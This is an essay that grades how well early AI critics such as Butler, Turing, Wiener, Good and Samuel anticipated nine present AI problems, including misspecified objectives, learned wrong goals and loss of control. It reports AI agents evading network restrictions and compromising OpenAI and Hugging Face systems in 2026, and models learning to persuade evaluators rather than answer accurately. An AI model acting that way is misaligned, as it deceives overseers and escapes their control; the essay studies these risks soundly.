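# How Well Early Critics of Artificial Intelligence Anticipated Today's Problems

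## Who the early critics were and how to score them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with building machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as prove theorems, hold conversations or make plans. The name dates from 1955, but arguments about thinking machines are older. Between the 1860s and about 1980, a few writers worked out many of the positions that people still dispute. Some expected machines to overtake humanity. Others thought that machines would pursue the wrong purposes, that computers would never be intelligent, or that computers should not do certain work even if they did it well. AI systems are now capable and widely used enough to test many of these arguments.

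Six writers carry most of the early debate:

- Samuel Butler (1863), an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, argued in a letter to a newspaper that machines were evolving faster than people and would come to rule them.
- Alan Turing (1950–51), the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the computer, proposed a conversational test for machines and said that thinking machines would probably outstrip their makers.
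- Norbert Wiener (1950–64), the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that a machine may pursue the purpose people put into it and not the one they meant.
- I. J. Good (1965), a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence behind.
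- Hubert Dreyfus (1965, 1972), an American philosopher, argued in a paper for the RAND Corporation and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do* that digital computers following rules could not match human intelligence.
- Joseph Weizenbaum (1972, 1976), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in an article in *Science* and then in the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should never hand certain tasks to computers.

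"Critic" is a loose word for this group. Turing designed computers and expected machines to think. The software engineer David Parnas recalls in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that Turing's 1950 paper refuted many of the arguments that no machine could pass his test. Good wanted someone to build the superior machine he described. Wiener had worked on aiming devices for anti-aircraft guns, and Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a mid-1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some of their views also conflict. If Dreyfus was right about digital computers, Good's intelligence explosion could not start on one. Weizenbaum's position does not depend on which of them was right, because it concerns what people ought to do with machines.

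Histories written by AI safety researchers can hide this disagreement. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces the fear of advanced machines from Butler through Turing and Wiener to Good. That line leaves out Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, which is reasonable for a history of one particular fear. But if we scored only the intellectual predecessors of today's safety researchers, we would learn little about how well early critics did as a whole.

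### From hand-written rules to language models

When Dreyfus and Weizenbaum wrote, AI mostly meant symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. A famous early example is the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon, which used rules of thumb to search for proofs in elementary logic. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the logic treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. In 1961 Newell and Simon introduced a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver, which they proposed as a theory of how people solve problems.

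Hand-written rules work when somebody can state them. Parnas studied under some of the field's founders at Carnegie Mellon University. He remembers their advice for writing a program that reads printed characters, which was to ask people how they tell an "8" from a "B" and program the answers. The proposed rules consistently failed, because people could tell the characters apart but could not explain how.

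Machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself from data or experience instead of following only hand-written rules, is a way around that obstacle. The idea is as old as the field. Turing speculated about building a machine with the capabilities of a child and then teaching it. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt proposed the Perceptron, a device that would learn to give the same output for every picture of a given class. Around 1964 a Carnegie Mellon student, Robert Dupchak, built a small box that kept beating his colleagues at matching pennies. It stored its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat.

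The Perceptron ran into trouble in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits. With a single layer of adjustable connections, it could not even compute "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. According to Chauvet, the symbolic camp had almost undisputed control of research money, graduate programmes and journals through the 1970s and into the early 1980s. This matters for the scores because a critic of AI in 1965 was mainly criticising hand-written rules, while today's systems descend from the Perceptron's tradition, which was then losing.

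Those systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, at first mainly to predict the next word. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the later stages. After the model has processed billions or trillions of examples, developers refine it, often by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not. To turn it into an AI agent, they add software that lets it use tools such as a web browser, keep notes and carry out plans with little supervision.

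Developers choose the data and the rewards, train the model, and then test it to find out how it behaves, because nobody writes down the rules it follows.

### Nine present problems

To find out whether the critics saw today's problems coming, one needs a list of today's problems. These are the nine used for scoring:

1. Misspecified objectives: people give a machine a goal or reward that differs from what they really want.
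2. Wrong learned goals: a system acquires an aim in training that its makers did not intend, and may conceal it.
3. Opacity: nobody, including a system's makers, can say why it did what it did.
4. Loss of control: people can no longer stop or correct a system.
5. AI speeding up AI research: AI systems help to build better AI systems, and progress may outrun the people who check it.
6. Over-trust and emotional attachment: users accept a system's output without scrutiny, or come to depend on the system emotionally.
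7. Delegation without responsibility: institutions hand grave decisions to machines, and no one answers for the result.
8. Misuse: people use AI deliberately to do harm, for instance in fraud or cyberattacks.
9. Competitive pressure: developers cut back on safety for fear that rivals will get ahead.

A misspecified objective and a wrong learned goal can lead to similar bad behaviour, but the fault lies in different places. Bengio and colleagues give an example of each. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the human evaluators but no more accurate. The objective was at fault, because the evaluators were in effect rewarding persuasiveness. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The researchers had rewarded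 the behaviour they wanted, which was collecting the coin, but the agent had learned to go to that location instead.

The same report is the main authority for calling these problems current. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It treats nearly everything on the list as a current concern, but its support is uneven. Bengio and colleagues found experts divided over how much AI would speed up AI research. Their point about delegation is mostly legal. They say that responsibility for a harm spreads across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that it is unclear whether existing liability law is adequate. Critch and Russell go further and make "diffusion of responsibility" the first of their six types of risk. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies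 interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes, with no single firm primarily responsible.

Whether a critic's warning about loss of control counts as correct can depend on how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet bring this about. A United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has since used a broader definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term wherever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The panel's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines a real case, in which AI agents got round network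 restrictions in training and tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company, and no human directed the individual steps. The broader definition is more useful for scoring because people can observe whether someone managed to stop a system, whereas an irreversible catastrophe might leave nobody alive to assess the predictions.

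Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight. They object that the panel treats it mainly as a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users actually want), which they think sidelines ordinary corporate liability and turns company misbehaviour into a technical puzzle. Their objection is a good reason to keep delegation and competitive pressure on the list, because a critic who blamed the owners of machines rather than the machines should also be able to score points.

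The list probably makes some of the critics look more prescient than they were. Bengio and colleagues cite Turing, Good and Wiener as early voices on loss of control, so old warnings may match present problems partly because researchers look for what those writers taught them to look for. The list also omits unemployment, bias and privacy, but claims about those still count for or against the critics who made them.

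### Four kinds of claim

Critics made claims of very different types, and it would be unfair to grade them all in the same way. (Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also sorted predictions by type in their 2014 study of famous AI predictions.)

A mechanism claim is a warning that a certain failure will follow if people build or use machines in a certain way. We can check it by finding a case where people did so and looking at what happened. A limit claim is a claim that machines of a certain kind will never do a certain thing. A single machine of that kind that does it refutes the claim, while each year without such a machine supports the claim only a little. A dated forecast is a prediction that something will happen by a certain time, so we can check it once that time comes.

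No experiment can refute the moral claim that people should not give a task to machines even if machines can do it. But moral claims usually depend on factual ones, such as the claim that judges will stop checking a machine's advice once they get used to it, and those factual claims can be scored.

A single sentence may contain more than one kind of claim. A writer in 1960 might have predicted that machines would run the courts by 1990, and would run them badly because nobody would be able to question their reasons. The dated forecast would be wrong, but the mechanism claim could still be right, so it needs its own grade.

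### Four tests and four grades

The first test is whether the claim could have turned out false. A claim that no events could have contradicted gets no grade, because what actually happened cannot support it either.

The next test is whether the critic named the right cause. A writer who predicts that a bridge will fall because its steel is weak has not understood the bridge if it falls because a ship hits it. Naming the right cause also makes an old warning useful in new cases, because machines change much faster than the reasons they go wrong.

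The third test is whether informed contemporaries denied the claim. If every engineer of the day would have agreed, the critic was repeating common knowledge. Silence is weak evidence either way, so a denial has to be on record, ideally in a printed reply from an AI researcher of the time.

The last criterion is whether the claim pointed to a remedy that somebody could have acted on. The remedy could be a design rule, a law or a refusal to build something, and it did not have to be complete.

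| Grade | What happened | What the critic had said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | The problem appeared | Predicted it in a form that could have proved false and named the right cause; in addition, informed contemporaries denied the claim or it pointed to a remedy |
| Partial | The problem appeared, perhaps only in a weak form or only in laboratory tests | Predicted it in a form that could have proved false, but fell short of a hit on the cause, on the extent of the problem, or on both of the last two tests |
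| Miss | The problem or ability appeared | Denied that it would, or never raised it |
| False alarm | The problem did not appear by the stated date, or did not appear although the stated conditions held | Warned that it would |

The table needs a small adjustment for claims about what computers would never do. Such a claim is a miss if computers now do the thing in question. If they still don't, the claim can be scored as a hit or a partial in the usual way. A warning whose conditions have not yet arisen stays ungraded, because it is too early to call it a false alarm.

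Suppose a newspaper columnist had written in 1930, "The machines we build in our pride will one day bring us grief." The method would give this prophecy no grade. It doesn't specify a date, a kind of machine or a kind of grief, so nothing could ever have shown it to be false. Almost any of the nine problems would seem to confirm it, and so would a car crash. It blames pride, but nobody can trace a particular failure to pride, and the only remedy it suggests is humility. Few engineers in 1930 would have disputed it, because machines were already injuring people every day.

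Now suppose the columnist had written that if a factory rewards a machine according to the machine's own count of finished parts, the count will rise faster than actual output. That prediction could easily have been wrong, and an engineer of the day could have rejected it. It also includes a cause and implies a remedy, which is for the factory owner to send someone to count the parts.

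## The view that machines will overtake us: Butler, Turing and Good

Butler, Turing and Good all expected machines to become more capable than people. Butler argued from evolution, Turing from the nature of digital computers, and Good from the fact that designing machines is itself intellectual work. Their arguments about who would be in charge afterwards are much less developed.

### Butler's evolving machines

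Butler made his case in a letter to *The Press* on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The letter was headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever. He thought they evolved through their usefulness to people, much as animals and plants evolve through natural selection, but far faster. People were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He predicted that, in the course of ages, people would find themselves the inferior race.

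Butler expected people to lose control through dependence, not attack, as more and more of them spent their lives tending machines. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off than before. The machines would feel no jealousy or greed, and they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler's remedy was "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. To anyone who objected that this was impossible, he replied that the objection proved people were already enslaved.

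That reply makes part of the letter impossible to test, since a refusal to destroy the machines counts as further evidence for Butler. He also gave no date. His claim about dependence is better, because it would have been wrong if people had remained able to give up any machine they liked. He also gave a cause for the dependence, people's interest in making useful machines more powerful.

In the preface to *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about an imaginary country, Butler recalled that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*. He had also written a second article for *The Press* that looked at machines from a different point of view, and he used it in the novel. In one chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, the narrator translates a treatise by a local writer that repeats much of the letter, including a passage in which small watches drive large clocks to extinction.

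The treatise adds an argument about consciousness. An observer of the early earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it, and would have been wrong. Machines' having little consciousness now is therefore no guarantee that they won't develop more. The imaginary author fears none of the existing machines, but he fears how fast they are changing. He wants people to check that change while they still can, even if that means destroying advanced machines that are harmless in themselves. He also imagines machines that can hear each other's signals without a driver's ears, and whose language has become as intricate as ours. To those who think human moral influence will keep machines in order, he answers that it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense. The letter of 1863, which described machines as serene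 and kindly rulers, expressed less concern about this.

### Turing's forecast and the nine objections

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In a later version of the question, the machine plays against a man instead of a woman.

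Turing then predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game well enough to fool an average interrogator at least three times in ten after five minutes of questions. He added that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Programs reached the standard for the game more than two decades later than he predicted.

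Turing based his storage figure on a rough estimate of the brain's capacity. He reported estimates of between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, inclined to the lower end, and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, could store about 165,000 digits, so his figure required about 6,000 times as much storage. He thought engineers would manage that, and that the main problem was programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce about a billion digits, provided that none of their work was discarded.

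Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a child machine and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to it, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. Turing saw that this is a slow way to teach because each signal carries so little information, so he also wanted the teacher to have a language for giving orders. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his teaching too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

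Much of the paper deals with nine objections to thinking machines. Turing collected these objections in order to answer them, so they should not count as his own predictions:

1. Theological: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and God has given no soul to machines. Turing replied that this puts a limit on God's power.
2. "Heads in the sand": the consequences would be too dreadful, so let us hope that machines cannot think.
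3. Mathematical: results in logic, one of them Turing's own, show that for any given machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of such limits.
4. Consciousness: a machine might write a sonnet but would feel nothing. Turing replied that we cannot check other people's feelings either, and politely assume that everyone thinks.
5. Various disabilities: a machine will never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought that people were generalising from the limited machines they had seen.
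6. Lady Lovelace's: a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.
7. Continuity in the nervous system: nerves do not work in separate steps as computers do. Turing replied that an interrogator could not exploit the difference.
8. Informality of behaviour: no set of rules covers everything a person should do, so people cannot be machines.
9. Extrasensory perception: a telepathic human player would beat the machine. Turing took the evidence for telepathy seriously and suggested a "telepathy-proof room".

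The second, sixth and eighth bear directly on whether machines could overtake people and what would happen if they did.

Turing thought that the "heads in the sand" objection affects most people who consider the matter, especially intellectuals, who value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. He declined to refute it, writing that consolation would be more appropriate and suggesting that it be sought in the transmigration of souls. The joke is fair, since a dreadful outcome can still be likely. But it leaves open whether the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, which anyone who agrees with Turing that machines will think still needs to answer.

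Lady Lovelace's objection is that a machine can do only what its makers know how to order it to do. If that were true, a machine could hardly escape its makers' control. Ada Lovelace made the remark in an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Turing followed the physicist Douglas Hartree in taking it to show only that she had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, not that no machine could. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns.

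Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, but a programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do.

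Turing's best reply to Lovelace comes later in the paper, where he discusses teaching. He writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour. Earlier he had wanted to allow for engineers who build a working machine by experiment and cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates. Together these remarks amount to a mechanism claim about opacity: people who produce intelligent behaviour by training will not fully understand what they have produced. Turing was cheerful about this, but it also implies that makers may have trouble correcting their machine.

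The informality objection is that people are not machines, because no rule book can say what a person should do in every situation. A driver can follow a rule to stop at red and go at green, for example, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that makes both lights show at once. Turing accepted the premise but pointed out that the conclusion does not follow. Even if everything that lives by a rule book is a machine, there may be machines that do not live by one.

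He then distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man will squeak if pinched. A creature without a complete set of rules of conduct may still obey laws of behaviour, and nobody can claim to have searched long enough to know that there are no such laws. Turing gave the example of a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one, although laws completely determined the program's behaviour.

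Turing's answer shows that a machine could in principle behave as informally as a person. It does not help anyone who hopes to build such a machine by writing out the rules of conduct, because Turing agreed that nobody could complete the list. His answer is therefore a much better defense of machine learning than of symbolic AI.

### Would the machines take control?

In two BBC broadcasts of about 1951, Turing turned to the consequences himself. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes the main passages. The argument in the talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" goes roughly like this:

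1. Suppose that people really can build intelligent machines.
2. These machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.
3. So, once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers".
4. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

The second premise gives some support to the third. A thinker that never dies can keep everything it learns, and one that talks to others like itself can also gain what they learn. Turing connected the third to the fourth only with the word "therefore". He needed a further premise, that whoever is much more intelligent ends up in control, but he neither stated nor defended it.

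In the other talk, first broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He compared this to the humiliation of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". That period runs until about 2951, so his prediction cannot yet be proved wrong. He did not say whether turning off the power would work, or suggest that a machine might try to stop anyone from doing it.

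Gonçalves reads Turing's talk of machines taking control as satire aimed at intellectuals who gave up independent thought to keep their power. He distinguishes three pictures of Turing that go back to people who knew him: a radical utopian, a childlike genius with a polite sense of humour, and an irresponsible scientist like Frankenstein. Gonçalves prefers the first. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, from whom Turing took the objection about consciousness, called him "a sort of scientific Shelley" after the Romantic poet. In the "heretical" talk, Turing predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

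Gonçalves thinks Turing was making a serious point despite the irony. He finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, and concludes that Turing believed the machines were possible. Turing also hoped for them. He hoped that individuals, not large corporations or states, would educate the child machines, and that the machines would help spread power through society.

If the broadcasts were only a joke, they contain no claims to grade. If Gonçalves is right, the prediction that machines will outstrip people still counts, because an ironic tone does not make a prediction any less true or false. On his reading, though, Turing would deserve less credit for warning the public about loss of control, because he looked forward to seeing the intellectuals humbled, even if he correctly said that it may happen. He would also have predicted that intelligent machines would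 spread power, and that prediction looks poor so far, since a few large companies train the most capable systems.

I find Gonçalves persuasive about the targets of the satire and less so about the mood as a whole.

 Turing also told his listeners that the prospect was "certainly something which can give us anxiety", and that sentence reads as a plain statement.

### Good's intelligence explosion

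In his 1950 paper Turing had already suggested that a machine might help to write its own programs. He had also compared minds to atomic piles: in a large enough pile, one incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that keeps growing, and he asked whether a machine could respond to ideas in the same way. Good turned this kind of thought into an argument. He gave talks on it in 1962 and 1963, and it appeared in print as Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It begins with a definition:

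1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

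The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs more support than Good gave it, because being able to design a better machine does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 50 per cent better, the next 25 per cent, the next 12.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, yet none gets beyond about 2.4 times the starting level. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too quickly, and each round must not take too long. Whether these conditions hold depends on how hard the remaining problems are and on how much time and equipment it takes to test a new design, neither of which can be worked out from Good's definition.

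The proviso in the fifth step is easy to miss. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before it, while *Good 1964*, on the blog flyingpenguin, reproduces the whole paragraph, including Good's remark that it was curious how seldom people made the point outside science fiction. The proviso is also rather odd, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its advice only if it is already docile. Good did not explain how to make the first machine docile.

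Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess while symbolic AI was on the rise. He did not try to guess the principles of later machines, because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design them.

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, collected the dates that Good gave over the years:

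| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

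All of these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 forecast was the most cautiously worded, since "more probable than not" allows for almost a 50% chance of being wrong. The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any of the dates.

### Why would a capable machine act against people?

None of the three writers explained why a machine more capable than people would harm them. Butler's machines rule kindly, and people drift into serving them. Turing went straight from machines being more intelligent to their taking control. Good saw that control was a separate question, but he mentioned it only in a proviso.

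A machine can surpass people in ability without aiming to take control from them. Chess programs have been able to beat every human champion for about two decades, and none has tried to take control of anything. A warning based on ability alone gives no way to tell a machine that obeys from one that does not. Butler, Turing and Good can therefore get only limited credit for anticipating loss of control, because a correct prediction must also identify the right cause. If an AI system resists its operators because of the goal it was given or learned, its greater intelligence is at most half of the explanation.

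Good came closer to today's problem in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". This remedy correctly places the difficulty in the machines' aims, but it reads as though giving a machine an aim only required remembering to do it.

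Butler comes closest to an answer with the example of a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots along the floor towards the light. The imaginary author of *The Book of the Machines* pictures it deciding to overshadow one neighbour and undermine another. It would do so because they are in the way of its growth, not out of hostility. Butler used the example to ask what consciousness is and did not apply it to how machines might treat people.

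Much later the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point about machines. It dismissed resentful robots as science fiction and argued that the danger was indifference, because people need scarce resources to survive and AI systems may have other uses for those resources. This explains how a machine could have a motive to harm people without malice, but only if it is pursuing something for which those resources are useful. It does not explain how a machine would come to have such an aim when its makers wanted it to serve them.

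## The view that machines will pursue the wrong purpose: Wiener and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener thought that a machine could ruin people while doing exactly what they had told it to do, even if it did not hate them or outthink them. Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. Butler, Turing and Good had not explained how a machine built to serve people could come to have a harmful aim. Wiener's explanation was that people give it that aim themselves when they poorly describe what they want.

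Wiener began with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. This is close to Lady Lovelace's objection, which Turing had attacked to show that machines could think. Wiener attacked the belief because people took comfort in it. They inferred that humans could always interfere with a machine they had made, and so they dismissed Butler's predictions. Wiener wanted to show that this inference fails for machines that learn.

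### A program that beat its programmer

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but did not tell it how much each feature mattered or even whether it was an advantage or a drawback.

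The program could not search every possible game. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune*, put the number of choices in a game at 10⁴⁰. The program therefore looked a few moves ahead and judged the resulting positions. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book finished in 1963, explained how such judgements can change with experience. A simple program gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and picks the move with the highest total. Suppose the weights are 9 for command of the board and 4 each for mobility and number of pieces. A move that gains two pieces and one unit of mobility then scores 12, and beats a move that gains one unit of command, which scores 9.

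A learning program also reviews finished games to find weights that fit the wins better than the losses. If it arrives at 10, 3 and 2, the capturing move scores 7 and the move that gains command scores 10. The program now chooses a different move in the same position, although nobody has told it to.

Wiener concluded that when a machine learns, its designers and operators lose "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. He granted that people can probably work out what any machine is doing eventually, but their understanding is not effective if it comes after the machine has finished.

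He also had an answer for anyone who said that Samuel must have built all of this intelligence into the program. In one sense that was true, Wiener wrote, but if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he would have had no difficulty in beating it. In fact it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period, until he studied the game a little more and regained the lead. (He may have lost it again, because in October 1964 Burck described the program as consistently beating him.)

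### Too fast to correct

People can usually state a purpose carelessly without harm, because they watch what happens and change course. Wiener called this feedback. He thought fast machines would prevent it by acting before people could correct them, much as a driver who sees a wall too late can't stop in time.

Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. A patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he receives no signals about the position of his legs. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late. Turing had spoken of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, which assumes that someone will recognize those moments.

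Wiener's warning does not depend on machines being more intelligent than people. He expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thinking for a long time. But a machine only has to be faster than people at one task for its work to get ahead of their understanding of it. His warning therefore applies long before Good's intelligence explosion, and to much less intelligent machines.

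Wiener wrote that if people cannot correct a machine while it is running, they had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ..." and not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

### Bottles, wars and wishes

Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from the stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

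Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and the owner can sell 6,000. After 180 days, 720,000 bottles are unsold. The factory has made 1.8 million bottles, as many as it could, so it has succeeded completely by the only measure in its program. If a bottle costs 5 cents to make and sells for 8 cents, the owner has spent $90,000 and taken in $86,400. He would have made a profit of $32,400 if the factory had produced only what he could sell.

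An owner who counted the stock every week would have caught the mistake at 28,000 bottles. But a factory ten times as fast, serving the same customers, would pile up 658,000 bottles in its first week, so a weekly count would help him little more than a half-yearly one did before. The instructions are also hard to repair. If the owner tells the factory to maximise sales instead, and it also sets the prices, it can do so by selling every bottle for a cent.

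Wiener's more serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Samuel's program had learned from many games of checkers, but no machine could learn from many nuclear wars, because nobody would be left to teach it. It would have to practise on a war game, and people would have to write the rules for winning. If they awarded ten points for each enemy base destroyed and deducted one for each of their own cities lost, a plan that destroyed two bases and lost ten cities would score ten points. Wiener warned that such a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything its country cared about, including survival.

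Wiener thought that people would have reasons not to tell a war machine that the country should survive. Nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so all estimates of the damage were conjecture, and those who made the lowest estimates could present themselves as patriots. Generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if everyone agreed that a nuclear war could not be won. On this account, the people who write a bad objective may benefit from what it leaves out, so the omission isn't always an oversight.

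Wiener took most of his other illustrations from stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for £200 on a magic talisman. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son, and offers £200 in consolation. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the spell to stop it. Wiener concluded that magic grants wishes literally, giving people what they ask for instead of what they should have asked for. His third story, about a fisherman who frees a genie from a jar, fits this moral poorly, because the genie has sworn to kill whoever lets him out and the danger does not come from a misunderstood wish.

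### The clever slave

Wiener also made a more general argument in the article, based on the history of slavery. Slave owners want their slaves to be intelligent, so that they can help, and also subservient. But Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that the Greek must often have dominated his master's actions. He thought that as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher level, the dominance Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

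Wiener's comparison of a machine to a Greek slave is the weakest of his arguments. The slave had wishes of his own, and would have had them even if he were free, but a machine need not have any. The comparison therefore assumes that the machine has wishes, which the bottle factory example does not.

A more modest version of the argument is that an assistant who is cleverer than his master will propose plans the master would never have thought of and cannot judge well. The master then either turns down the help or accepts decisions he doesn't understand, and the better the help is, the more often he will accept. Control can pass to a machine in this way even if it has no aims of its own. But this is the slow dependence that Butler described in his letter, and it gives no reason to expect a machine to resist its owner.

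### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Its apparent intentions, he wrote, are those of its programmer or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

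Samuel knew better than most people that machines can surprise us, and his case is much stronger because it allows for this. He told Burck that programs would one day instruct machines to modify their own rules, to modify the way they modified them, and even to design and build more powerful machines. But somebody would first have to show a machine how to do each of these things. A rule for changing rules is still a rule that a person wrote. Samuel saw no point, however many layers of rules there were, at which a machine could acquire a purpose of its own.

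Samuel also thought that people's control over machines would keep up with the machines' ability. He thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than being intelligent does, so the makers of a machine capable enough to be dangerous would understand it very well. This fitted symbolic AI, whose rules were written by hand. He insisted that his checkers program beat him using only methods known to people. It had a perfect memory, great accuracy and enormous speed, and could make in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

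Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, which was that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Even if someone built one, he thought people's control over it would grow with their understanding of it.

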